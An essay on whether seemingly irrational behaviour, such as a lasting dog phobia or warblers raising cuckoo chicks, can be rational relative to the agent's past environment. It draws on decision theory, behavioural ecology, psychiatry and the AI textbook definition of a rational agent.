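# Whether seemingly irrational behaviour can be rational relative to the agent's past environment

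## What makes behaviour rational or irrational

People and animals often respond to the present in ways that made better sense in the past. A fear may persist after the danger that caused it has gone, or an instinct may fail in surroundings unlike those in which it evolved. An observer who considers only the present will call such behaviour irrational, but one who knows its history may want to call it rational relative to the agent's past environment. An agent's past environment is the set of conditions under which it acquired the response, whether through natural selection, its own learning or, for a machine, training.

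Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what makes behaviour rational, partly because they use the word "rational" for different things. But even people who share a definition can disagree about which environment to apply it to, or about whether to judge a single act or the general rule behind it.

### Three cases

A woman who was bitten by a dog at six still crosses the road at forty to avoid an elderly spaniel on a lead. According to the review *Are children and dogs best friends?*, parents often trace a child's phobia to a dog attack or to their own fear of dogs. A phobic child may expect an attack, but a phobic adult feels intense anxiety despite knowing that one is unlikely. The woman's fear looks irrational because it does not vary with what she believes.

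A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than the warbler. The chick hatched from an egg that a cuckoo laid in the warbler's nest, so the warbler spends weeks raising another species' young and gains no descendants from it. The behaviour seems irrational because of this result, whether or not it conflicts with anything the warbler believes.

The last case comes from Alex Kacelnik, a biologist who studies decision-making in animals. A chess player avoids a certain position because she had a toothache when she first saw it. Avoiding it may even be good chess, if the position happens to be a losing one. But her reason looks irrational, because a toothache is no evidence of how good a position is.

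### Expected utility and consistent choice

Under expected utility theory, the orthodox account in decision theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act *A*, one multiplies the utility *U* of each possible outcome *o* by the probability *P* of that outcome given the act, and adds up the results:

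$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order of preference would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

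The formula doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Different decision theorists have used the agent's own degrees of belief, the objective chances, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. This choice determines whether it is rational for the woman to cross the road to avoid the spaniel. Suppose crossing lowers her utility by 1 unit and a bite would lower it by 100. Crossing is better whenever the chance of a bite exceeds 1 in 100. If she believes the chance is 1 in 20, walking on has an expected loss of 5 units, so crossing is better by her own degrees of belief. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.01 units, so walking on is better by the objective chances.

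She may accept the lower figure herself, as phobic adults often would. Then she fails by her own estimate, unless the terror of passing the dog counts as a harm in itself, which it probably should. But then the calculation justifies crossing the road only given the fear, and the fear still needs its own justification.

Economists often ask instead whether an agent's choices are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. An agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions if and only if some utility function represents them as maximising expected utility. Completeness requires that she can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if she likes *B* at least as much as *A*, and *C* at least as much as *B*, she likes *C* at least as much as *A*. Continuity requires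 that if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Independence requires that her preference between *A* and *B* stays the same when each is combined with the same chance of some third thing.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone might be willing to swap *A* for *B* and *B* for *C*, but strictly prefer *A* to *C*. She will make both swaps, then pay a little to exchange *C* for *A*, so she ends up with *A* again but less money.

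Consistency of this kind does not limit what an agent may want, and it limits what she may believe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as "a minimal account of rationality", one that leaves aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable. A woman who consistently treated every spaniel as deadly would count as rational on this account.

### Appropriate reasons

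The chess player's fault lies in her reasons, which neither the formula nor the axioms can take into account. Philosophers and cognitive psychologists usually think of rationality in terms of reasons, and the dictionary defines it that way too. Bateson (2010), in *Rational Choice Behavior*, traces a similar usage to Charles Darwin, who contrasted rational action with reflex and instinct and thought it implied "conscious knowledge of the relation between means employed and ends attained". Since nobody can observe consciousness in an animal, Bateson drops that requirement. She calls a process of choice rational if the resulting behaviour gives evidence of flexible, goal-directed information processing based on representations of the world.

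Psychiatry's standard for irrational fear has changed. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, quoted in *Validation of the Turkish version of the Phobic Stimuli Response Scales*, defines a phobia as a "persistent and irrational fear". Older diagnostic criteria required patients to recognise that their fear was excessive or unreasonable. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety, posttraumatic stress* and related disorders note that the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, replaced that condition with a requirement that the fear be out of proportion to the danger. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, compares the fear with the actual risk, and *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders* adds that clinicians must allow for cultural norms and for the conditions to which the person is normally exposed. Someone who lives among packs of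 stray dogs may therefore fear dogs a good deal without having a phobia. Clinicians already judge fear relative to an environment, but they use the one the patient lives in now, and a bite thirty-four years ago does not change the risk that a spaniel poses today.

### The rational agent in AI

The textbook definition of rationality in computer science takes the agent's history into account. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) make rationality depend on four things: the measure of success, the actions the agent can take, what it knows about its environment, and everything it has perceived so far, which they call its percept sequence. For each possible percept sequence, an ideal rational agent takes the action that it can expect to maximise the measure of success, given the evidence in that sequence and whatever built-in knowledge it has.

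By this definition, two agents can face the same spaniel and rationally do different things, because one of them has been bitten before and so has a different percept sequence. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that an agent was irrational. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He acted rationally, because he couldn't have foreseen the door. They also count a clock as acting rationally when its owner carries it from California to Australia and it shows the wrong time, because it has no means of perceiving the move.

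The definition also requires an agent to gather information and learn from it, which counts against calling the woman rational. Russell and Norvig call it irrational to step into a busy road without looking, even if the pedestrian has perceived no lorry, because crossing blind is too risky and a rational agent would have looked first. Their example of a failure to learn is a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest and still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance with it. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds a sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times without changing the plan. Russell and Norvig conclude that such agents lack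 autonomy because they rely on built-in assumptions where they should learn from what they perceive.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) survey the field in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and find that AI researchers have not settled on this definition or any other. Proposed definitions range from perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximise utility with every act, to bounded optimality, which requires only that it run the best program its computing resources allow.

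### Kacelnik's three senses

Kacelnik sorted the competing definitions of rationality by discipline, and his labels are still used. PP-rationality, the sense used by philosophers and psychologists, requires an agent to reach its beliefs or actions by appropriate reasons. E-rationality, used by economists, requires only that choices be consistent enough for an observer to describe them as maximising some utility. B-rationality, used by biologists, applies to behaviour that maximises inclusive fitness across a relevant set of circumstances. Inclusive fitness counts the copies of an individual's genes that it passes on through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives.

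The chess player is not PP-rational, but she may well be E-rational if she avoids the position every time. As for B-rationality, chess has little bearing on fitness, but a general tendency to avoid whatever accompanied pain could well have been useful to her ancestors. The warbler is harder to classify. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, distinguishes the irrational, which fails a standard that applies to it, from the arational, to which the standard does not apply. If a warbler feeds any open beak in its nest without reasoning, it is arational in the PP sense, though its feeding may be perfectly consistent, and so E-rational. Whether it is B-rational depends on the phrase "a relevant set of circumstances", because feeding this chick only lowers the warbler's fitness, while feeding the chicks in its nest generally does not.

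Animals sometimes show both E-rationality and B-rationality, even when few people would say they act for reasons. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let male flies choose among females from different inbred lines. The males' choices were E-rational because their preferences formed a transitive ranking, and B-rational because they increased the number of the males' offspring.

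Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, draw on work by Kacelnik and two co-authors to conclude that satisfying the economists' axioms of consistent choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. It is not sufficient because an animal could consistently prefer poison to food. It is more surprising that it is not necessary, since one might expect an animal that maximises fitness to choose consistently. But McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, argue that selection can favour choices that violate transitivity, or that change when an apparently irrelevant option is added.

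Some apparent violations of rationality come from the way an experiment is run. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik pointed out in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that an option's value depends partly on the chooser's state. People can be told about the options, but animals have to learn them through training. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), a summary of the work, explains that this training can unintentionally alter an animal's physiological state. A hungrier bird may then choose differently from a well-fed one and look inconsistent. Knowing the bird's recent past removes the appearance of irrationality without changing the definition of rationality.

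Biologists mostly assume that behaviour is B-rational, which weakens B-rationality as a verdict. Bateson says the definition is in some sense trivial, because behavioural ecologists start from it and test only more specific hypotheses, such as whether a foraging bird maximises its net rate of energy intake. The claim that the warbler is B-rational may therefore be an assumption of the research programme rather than a finding about warblers.

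### Acts, policies and processes

Much of the confusion about these cases comes from shifting between evaluating an act, a policy, and the process that produced the policy. An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it may observe. The process could be, for example, natural selection, learning, or the work of a designer.

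Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above fifty per cent will carry it on some dry days. The umbrella is no use on those days, but the policy may still be the best one available. The warbler's defender argues in the same way, conceding that the feeding trip gains the bird nothing but defending the rule that led to it. How good a policy is depends on where the agent uses it. Houston, McNamara and Steer observe in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform equally well in the environment where they evolved, but that some of them may perform very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory.

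An agent may not deserve credit for the process that produced its behaviour. Russell and Norvig suppose that the manufacturer of their travelling clock had foreseen the trip to Australia and built in a mechanism to reset the hands on the right day. The clock would then show the right time, but they remark that the intelligence would seem to belong to its designer. Anyone who calls the warbler rational because selection shaped it well has to explain why the same remark does not apply to the warbler.

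### Three timescales

"Past environment" can cover very different timescales. Selection works over generations, so an inherited response may have been shaped by conditions thousands of years ago. Bhui and colleagues date selection on the gene that lets adults digest milk to between 2,000 and 20,000 years ago. Development and learning take place within one life. For people, Bhui and colleagues would add the selection of firms by markets and the evolution of cultures. Several of these processes can also contribute to a single response. The woman's fear may come partly from one afternoon when she was six, partly from having frightened parents, and partly from an inherited readiness to fear animals with teeth.

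For a machine the past environment is its training, and engineers can usually say when that ended and deployment began. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this to put a number on the problem. Their agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In a situation *s*, the loss from taking action *a* instead of the best action *a*° is

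$$Q^*(s, a^\circ) - Q^*(s, a)$$

where *Q*\* is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes the given action and acts optimally afterwards. They add up this loss over a run, once for training and once for deployment, and compare the totals. One part of the gap comes from differences between the two environments, and the rest from the limits of what the agent learned in training.

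An agent that keeps acting as it was trained to after the world has changed scores badly on this measure. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may be rational relative to its own beliefs. They choose the objective standard anyway, arguing that the training of modern systems is too large and opaque to inspect and that behaviour is what affects people. These are practical reasons for measuring behaviour, and one can accept them and still ask whether the agent reasoned well from the information it had.

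### Conditioning, avoidance and extinction

Conditioning is learning from how events go together. In Pavlovian conditioning, a cue that regularly comes before something good or bad begins to trigger a reaction by itself, as when Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. A cue that predicts harm may trigger freezing or withdrawal. The reaction occurs whether or not it helps. In instrumental conditioning, the agent repeats actions that had good consequences and drops those that had bad ones. One experience can be enough for either kind of conditioning if it is bad enough.

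Avoidance is behaviour that keeps the agent away from the cue or from the harm it predicts. When the woman crosses the road to avoid the spaniel, her fear subsides, and the relief makes her more likely to cross next time. Crossing also prevents her from learning what the spaniel would have done.

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the agent repeatedly meets the cue without the expected outcome. If the woman sat beside one calm dog after another, her fear would normally weaken, which is what therapists rely on when they treat phobias by exposure. Avoiding dogs prevents this, so her fear may have lasted thirty-four years because she got no new evidence, rather than because she ignored it. That probably doesn't excuse her, since she could have sought the evidence out.

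### Four views

There are four competing views on how the history of such a response affects its rationality. On the evolutionary view, a response can be rational because it fitted the conditions under which natural selection shaped it, even if it no longer works well. On the learning view, an aversion is reasonable if the agent's own experience supported it. On the policy view, we should judge the rule behind an act, so an act with bad results can be rational if it belongs to the best rule the agent could have had. On the present-standpoint view, an act is rational only if it suits the agent's current evidence and aims. The past explains how the agent came to do it but can't justify it by itself.

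## The evolutionary view: responses fitted to ancestral conditions

The case for the evolutionary view starts from the ordinary practice of judging a choice by how well it serves a goal. Holding one's breath, for example, makes sense when swimming under water but not when resting. An evolved response has something like a goal, which is to solve the problem it solved for the agent's ancestors, so on this view it would be odd to judge the response by how well it handles a problem those ancestors never faced.

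The test, then, is whether the response comes from the best rule available at the time. Selection acts only on rules that an animal's body and senses can carry out, and no animal can be certain whether a rustle in the grass is a lion. Any available rule will therefore make mistakes, and the best one is the rule whose mistakes do the least harm in total, even if it makes many of them.

### The smoke detector principle

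The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse worked out how often defences such as fear, vomiting and cough would misfire under the best rule for triggering them. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) compares them to household smoke alarms. People put up with frequent false alarms because a missed fire could be a catastrophe.

Suppose that fleeing costs an animal *C*<sub>R</sub>, that an attack it fails to avoid costs *C*<sub>H</sub>, and that fleeing gives complete protection. If the probability of an attack is *p*, an animal that stays loses *pC*<sub>H</sub> on average. An animal that flees loses *C*<sub>R</sub> whether or not there was any danger. Fleeing is therefore better whenever

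$$p > \frac{C_R}{C_H}$$

If fleeing only reduces the harm, *C*<sub>H</sub> is the amount of harm it prevents, so the probability of danger needed to justify fleeing doubles when fleeing prevents only half the harm.

If fleeing means a loss of 1 unit and an attack a loss of 100, as in the earlier example of the woman and the spaniel, the threshold for fleeing is a 1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that 5 per cent of encounters with a certain kind of animal once led to an attack, but only 0.1 per cent do now.

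| | Past environment (5% attack) | Present environment (0.1% attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from staying | 5 | 0.1 |
| Loss from fleeing | 1 | 1 |
| Share of flights that are false alarms | 95% | 99.9% |
| Better rule | Flee | Stay |

In the past environment, the rule saved 4 units per encounter even though 95 of every 100 flights were false alarms. In the present environment, the same rule wastes 0.9 units per encounter. An observer who only counted false alarms would hardly notice a difference between the two environments, so a high rate of false alarms is poor evidence that a defence is malfunctioning.

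Nesse gives the example of a noise that might come from a lion, where fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack would mean a loss equivalent to 10,000. Fleeing is again worthwhile above a threshold of 1 per cent, and Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold, because a louder noise is more likely to be a lion. An earlier calculation in Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, based on signal detection theory, allows for this. It assumes that the strengths of dangerous and harmless cues follow two overlapping bell curves, with averages two standard deviations apart. If both kinds of cue are equally common and the danger would do ten times as much harm as the defence, the best threshold catches 98.6 per cent of dangers, and about 37 per cent of all responses are false alarms. If the danger would do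 1,000 times as much harm, false alarms rise to 50 per cent. If, in addition, only one cue in ten comes from real danger, they rise to 89 per cent. Sharper senses, represented by doubling the distance between the curves, bring the last figure down only to 65 per cent. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls finding such results hard to believe at first.

The principle doesn't justify caution in general. Nesse's own counterexample is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000, and Nesse suspects that the lost parking outweighs the ban's benefit. The calculation also assumes that fleeing sets an animal back by the same amount each time. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a model of when animals should flee at the alarms of other species, drops that assumption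 and includes energy reserves that run down, since an animal near starvation may not have the energy to flee again.

A bigger weakness is that Nesse could find no data, for any biological defence, on how the cues of danger and the harmless cues are distributed. The evidence that defences are oversensitive is mostly indirect. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, for example, points out that painkillers are often safe, which suggests that people often feel more pain than they need. That fits the smoke detector principle, but one would expect the same thing if life had become less dangerous, or if selection had never tuned the defence very well.

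### Error management

In 2000 the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied similar reasoning to human judgement, and Haselton later developed it with Daniel Nettle. According to their error management theory, when one kind of error is more harmful than another, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one, even if the bias increases the total number of errors. In the past environment of the example above, an animal that always fled would be wrong 95 times in 100 and lose 100 units, while one that always stayed would be wrong only 5 times but lose 500.

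The best-known application of Haselton and Buss's theory is to men who overestimate women's sexual interest in them. The theory supposes that missing a chance to reproduce reduced an ancestral man's reproductive success more than a rebuff did. Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, mention the more everyday example of people refusing to drink from a sterile glass of the kind used for urine samples. Refusing does them almost no harm, while drinking from a contaminated glass could do a good deal.

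The theory explains biased action better than it explains biased belief. An animal that correctly put the chance of a lion at 5 per cent, and fled because the stakes were high, would do just as well as one convinced the lion was there. So even if one error is more harmful than the other, that is no reason to hold a false belief, unless evolved minds cannot separate the odds from the stakes, or can do so only by using extra resources. Huneman and Martens accept that a B-rational mechanism may produce beliefs that are irrational in the PP sense. The woman's case seems to be one of biased action, since her belief about the spaniel may be accurate.

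### Mismatch

Mismatch is a difference between past and present environments that makes a once useful response harmful. People often confuse it with the smoke detector principle, but false alarms would be common even if the environment had never changed. In the worked example, mismatch is the fall in the attack rate from 5 to 0.1 per cent, which did not cause the 95 false alarms in 100 that came before it. *Evolutionary psychiatry*, an article about a new group of psychiatrists interested in the subject, attributes patients' unnecessary suffering to both: their defences were oversensitive to begin with, and modern life is less dangerous than ancestral life was.

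Nesse gives an example of mismatch that involves hardly any uncertainty. When the heart fails to pump enough blood, the resulting change in pressure causes the kidneys to retain fluid. In ancestral conditions, low pressure was nearly always caused by dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response. In heart failure it makes the condition worse, so doctors prescribe diuretics to counteract it.

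Fear is more complicated, because animals adjust their defences to experience. Repeated harmless exposure raises the threshold for a response, a process called extinction, and Nesse notes that narrow escapes lower it. Many people with snake phobias live in cities and almost never see a snake, so they get no practice in telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones. In panic disorder, the adjustment may itself cause harm. A panic attack lowers the threshold for the next one, just as a real predator attack would, and people today can stay at home for weeks.

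In Nesse's account, normal mechanisms can produce pathology when they respond to novel cues, and the patient may well need treatment. Nesse does not call these responses rational. A defender of the evolutionary view also has to claim that a response should be called rational because of what it once did. The biology is compatible with that claim but doesn't establish it.

### Rules that look biased in the laboratory

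A laboratory can also differ from the environment in which an animal's behaviour evolved. Houston, McNamara and Steer use the matching law as an example. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found in 1961 that pigeons divided their pecks between two keys roughly in proportion to the food each key had supplied. On some laboratory schedules, an animal that matches gets less food than it could. Houston and colleagues suggest that this loss may be a side effect of a rule that worked well where it evolved.

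When an animal's choice looks irrational, the animal may be right and the researcher wrong about what is optimal. An experimenter who leaves out something that matters in the wild will calculate the wrong optimum. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, give an example. An option that an animal doesn't choose now may still protect it against a run of bad luck later, so adding or removing that option can change which of the others is best.

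In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues develop this into a general explanation of apparent biases. Most models and experiments use a constant environment or one in which each trial is independent of the last. But natural environments are patchy and usually autocorrelated, meaning that conditions here and now resemble those nearby and in the recent past.

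The simplest model has two states, such as plentiful and scarce food. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> be the chance per day that plenty turns to scarcity, and *c*<sub>B</sub> the chance that scarcity turns to plenty. If both are 0.1, each state lasts ten days on average, and tomorrow's conditions will probably match today's. If the two chances add up to 1, tomorrow's conditions don't depend on today's. If they add up to less than 1, conditions are positively autocorrelated, and an animal that evolved in such a world should let the recent past influence its choices.

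Several odd findings make sense if behaviour is fitted to ancestral conditions. A gambler who expects a winning streak at roulette to continue is wrong about the wheel, but the same expectation would help someone looking for berries, because berries grow in clumps. Honeybees trained on a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only had the weaker one. This looks irrational if only the current reward matters, but in a world that fluctuates unpredictably, past conditions carry information about how conditions are likely to change. The standard experiment removes that connection, and the bees behave as if it were still there.

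Selection can favour animals that seem, on any single day, too optimistic about the danger from predators. Suppose an animal must survive a long season before it can breed, and predators are either common all season or rare all season, with no cue to show which. If they are common, the animal will almost certainly die whatever it does. Its caution matters only if they are rare, so selection favours the level of caution that is best when predators are rare. If the density of predators varied independently from day to day, the animal should instead respond to the average risk.

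The smoke detector principle predicts excessive caution, while this model predicts too little caution. They don't contradict each other, because they describe different conditions, but a theorist free to choose the conditions could explain a bias in either direction. Fawcett and colleagues recognise this problem and call for models that predict which species should show the strongest bias. They expect stronger biases in animals that depend on short-lived, clumped food, such as nectar feeders, than in grazers. The existing evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers have found a contrast effect like the honeybees' in bumblebees, starlings and several mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. Shared ancestry might explain this pattern as well as ecology does.

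Evidence from the wild is scarcer still. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* reports on a bias in which a monkey gives little weight to a less preferred food when it is offered with a favourite. The study argues that such choices can be biologically rational, but leaves for future work whether wild monkeys have the bias and whether it affects their fitness.

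### Cuckoos and their hosts

The biologists who have studied reed warblers most closely are not sure that feeding a cuckoo chick is a case of a good rule gone wrong, though it looks like one. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, sets out two explanations. Hosts may accept parasites because better defences have not had time to evolve (evolutionary lag), or acceptance may be an equilibrium, the best a host can do given what it would lose by rejecting them.

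A female common cuckoo visits the nest in the afternoon, while the hosts are still laying. She removes one egg and lays her own in its place in under ten seconds. Her egg hatches first, and within hours the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the remaining eggs and any other chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight. Its calls help it get enough food. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that a week-old cuckoo can beg as loudly as a whole brood of the hosts' own chicks.

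Many cuckoo hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. Birds that cuckoos cannot use because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds seldom do this, so the defence probably evolved in response to cuckoos. The cuckoos in turn evolved eggs that resemble their hosts'. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that hosts of the cuckoos with the closest egg mimicry reject 60 to 100 per cent of foreign eggs, compared with 0 to 40 per cent among hosts of cuckoos with poorer mimicry.

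Rejecting a cuckoo egg is risky when it closely matches the host's own eggs. Davies and colleagues estimated the risk for reed warblers, which lay four eggs on average. A warbler that accepts every egg keeps all four of its own if no cuckoo has laid in the nest and loses them all if one has. A warbler that tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and the cuckoo then hatches and destroys the rest. The other 70 per cent of the time, it removes the cuckoo's egg but breaks half an egg of its own on average, so it keeps 2.5 of the three eggs the cuckoo had left. Overall, it keeps an average of 1.75 eggs (0.7 × 2.5). If there was no cuckoo egg, the same bird still makes a mistake 30 per cent of the time and throws out an average of 1.2 of its own eggs when it does, so it keeps about 3.6.

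| Eggs the warbler keeps, on average | Cuckoo egg in the nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 4 |
| Reject | 1.75 | 3.6 |

A warbler that rejects an egg gains 1.75 eggs if its nest is parasitised and loses 0.4 if it is not, so rejecting is the better rule only if cuckoos parasitise more than about 19 per cent of nests. The arithmetic is the same as for the smoke detector, except that a false alarm does more harm here. On the fenland that Davies studied, cuckoos parasitised 22 per cent of nests in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1986, and across Britain the rate was 6 per cent. Accepting was therefore usually the better rule, and the warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs.

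The warblers also changed their behaviour when the risk of parasitism changed. When Davies and a colleague placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of these eggs rose to 56 per cent. At Wicken Fen, where parasitism fell from 22 per cent to between 2 and 6 per cent over about a decade, rejection of badly matched eggs dropped from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies considers that too fast for genetic change, so individual birds probably adjust to the number of cuckoos around them. A warbler that accepts a well-matched egg may therefore be following a rule that suits its present environment.

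A warbler's acceptance of a cuckoo chick is harder to explain, because the chick looks nothing like a young warbler. The biologist Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993). Suppose a bird learns what its own chicks look like from its first brood and rejects any different chick in later years. If its first nest contained a cuckoo, it will mistake the cuckoo for its own kind and reject its real young from then on.

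As a simplified example, suppose cuckoos parasitise 10 per cent of nests and a warbler learns what its chicks look like from its first brood. At any later nest, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.9) that its first chick was a cuckoo and its present chicks are its own, so it rejects them and loses a brood. There is also a 9 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.1) that its first chicks were its own and the present one is a cuckoo, so it rejects the cuckoo and saves some weeks of work. These chances are equal whatever the rate of parasitism. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if the work saved is worth more than an entire brood, which is unlikely, since the cuckoo has already thrown out the warbler's eggs. Learning to recognise eggs is less risky, because the bird sees its own next to the cuckoo's. Lotem's model also explains why chick discrimination occurs mostly in host species whose young grow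 up alongside the parasite.

If Lotem is right, feeding whatever hatches is the best rule for a warbler, because the alternative risks killing its own chicks. But Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that the model applies only to birds that have to learn. Many first-year breeders reject foreign eggs without previous experience, which suggests that some recognition is inborn. In Australia, small birds called gerygones drop living bronze-cuckoo chicks out of the nest. In one of the two studies that found this, a small sample of birds did so soon after the cuckoo hatched and made no mistakes.

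*Nestling discrimination without recognition* (Grim, Kleven and Mikulica, 2003) raises the possibility that hosts of the common cuckoo might reject its chicks without recognising them. A bird that deserted any nest in which feeding went on much longer than usual would abandon some cuckoos this way. Reed warblers reportedly desert about 15 per cent of cuckoo chicks. Whether feeding the chick is the best available rule therefore depends on which other rules warblers could follow, and biologists have not settled that.

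Lag is more plausible for some other hosts. The dunnock lays plain turquoise eggs and accepts a cuckoo's pale brown, heavily spotted one, although cuckoos parasitise it about as often as they do species that have learned to reject. Old hosts of cowbirds, which are American brood parasites, reject more strongly than new hosts. Davies expects a mixture of lag and equilibrium across species. If the dunnock is lagging, its rule can be defended only as the best one for a past without cuckoos. The warbler's rule needs no such appeal to the past if its acceptance is at equilibrium, because the rule is then the best one now.

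### Ecological rationality

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd use the term ecological rationality for the fit between a decision rule and the structure of an environment. They focus mainly on heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Huneman and Martens describe the underlying idea as a trade-off. A quick procedure that takes little effort and usually chooses well can increase an animal's fitness more than a demanding one that never violates an axiom.

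One of Gigerenzer's examples is that people reason badly with probabilities and much better with counts. Suppose that 1 per cent of dogs are dangerous, that 80 per cent of dangerous dogs growl at strangers, and that 10 per cent of harmless dogs do too. Few people can say how likely a growling dog is to be dangerous. Stated in counts, 10 of every 1,000 dogs are dangerous, and 8 of those growl, as do 99 of the 990 harmless ones. It is then easy to see that 8 of the 107 growling dogs, or about 7 per cent, are dangerous. Gigerenzer's explanation is that our ancestors met events one at a time and had no use for percentages.

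"Ecological rationality" has two meanings, and a behaviour can be rational in one sense but not the other. Fawcett and colleagues define it as a rule's fit to the environment in which it evolved. Fear of snakes in a city without snakes is rational in this sense, although it does not fit the present environment. Gigerenzer and his collaborators often test rules against present-day tasks. In their recognition heuristic, someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. The guess is usually right because newspapers mention large cities more often, but this use of the rule had no ancestral counterpart.

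Gigerenzer and Todd's results therefore support the evolutionary view less than they may seem to. A heuristic's success on today's problems is a good reason to call it rational today, but the woman's fear of the spaniel would fail that standard.

Huneman and Martens see mismatch and trade-off as ends of a continuum, since ancestors may have met a given modern environment rarely rather than never. They also repeat Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's 1979 warning about adaptive explanations in general. Without quantitative models and evidence, one can always suppose that a rule did well in whatever circumstances mattered most, and Kacelnik's phrase "a relevant set of circumstances" is vague enough to allow this.

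### Whether selection favours inconsistency

In the evolutionary explanations so far, errors are by-products of a good rule. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston made the stronger claim that inconsistent choice can itself be adaptive. Huneman and Martens give a simplified version of the model behind this claim, in which an animal tries to collect as much energy as possible over 20 units of time.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat |
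|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 18 | 10 |

Foods A and C disappear after the first choice, but B remains if it was there at the start. Between A and B, the animal should take B, because eating B four times gives 32 units of energy, while A gives 20. Between B and C, it should take C and then eat B twice, for 34 units. Between A and C, it should take A, because C gives only 18 units and no food remains afterwards. The animal therefore prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A, which violates transitivity. If all three foods are present, it should choose C, so adding B reverses its choice between A and C.

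Huneman and Martens reply that the animal's behaviour is E-rational after all. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. The acquaintance then offers cocaine as well, and you decide to stay at home. You have learned something about your host from the second offer, which explains why your preference between tea and home seems to have reversed. Similarly, the presence of B indicates what the animal will be able to eat later. Its preferences are over whole sequences of meals: C followed by two Bs gives 34, four Bs give 32, A gives 20, and C alone gives 18. It ranks these sequences consistently and always takes the best one available.

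The reply works well here because the sequences differ in energy. If no such real difference were required, the reply would be too easy, since one can make any choices look consistent by describing the options finely enough. The reply also works only if the menu carries information about the future. T. Andrew Hurly and M. Dee Oseen found that wild rufous hummingbirds choosing between two flowers preferred the one whose nectar varied less, but those choosing among three preferred the one with intermediate variation. If the third flower in such a test gives no information about later meals, the redescription is true of the environment in which the rule evolved but false of the experiment. One can still say that the bird acts as if the menu were informative, but that returns to the evolutionary view, which leaves open whether acting on an outdated assumption is rational.

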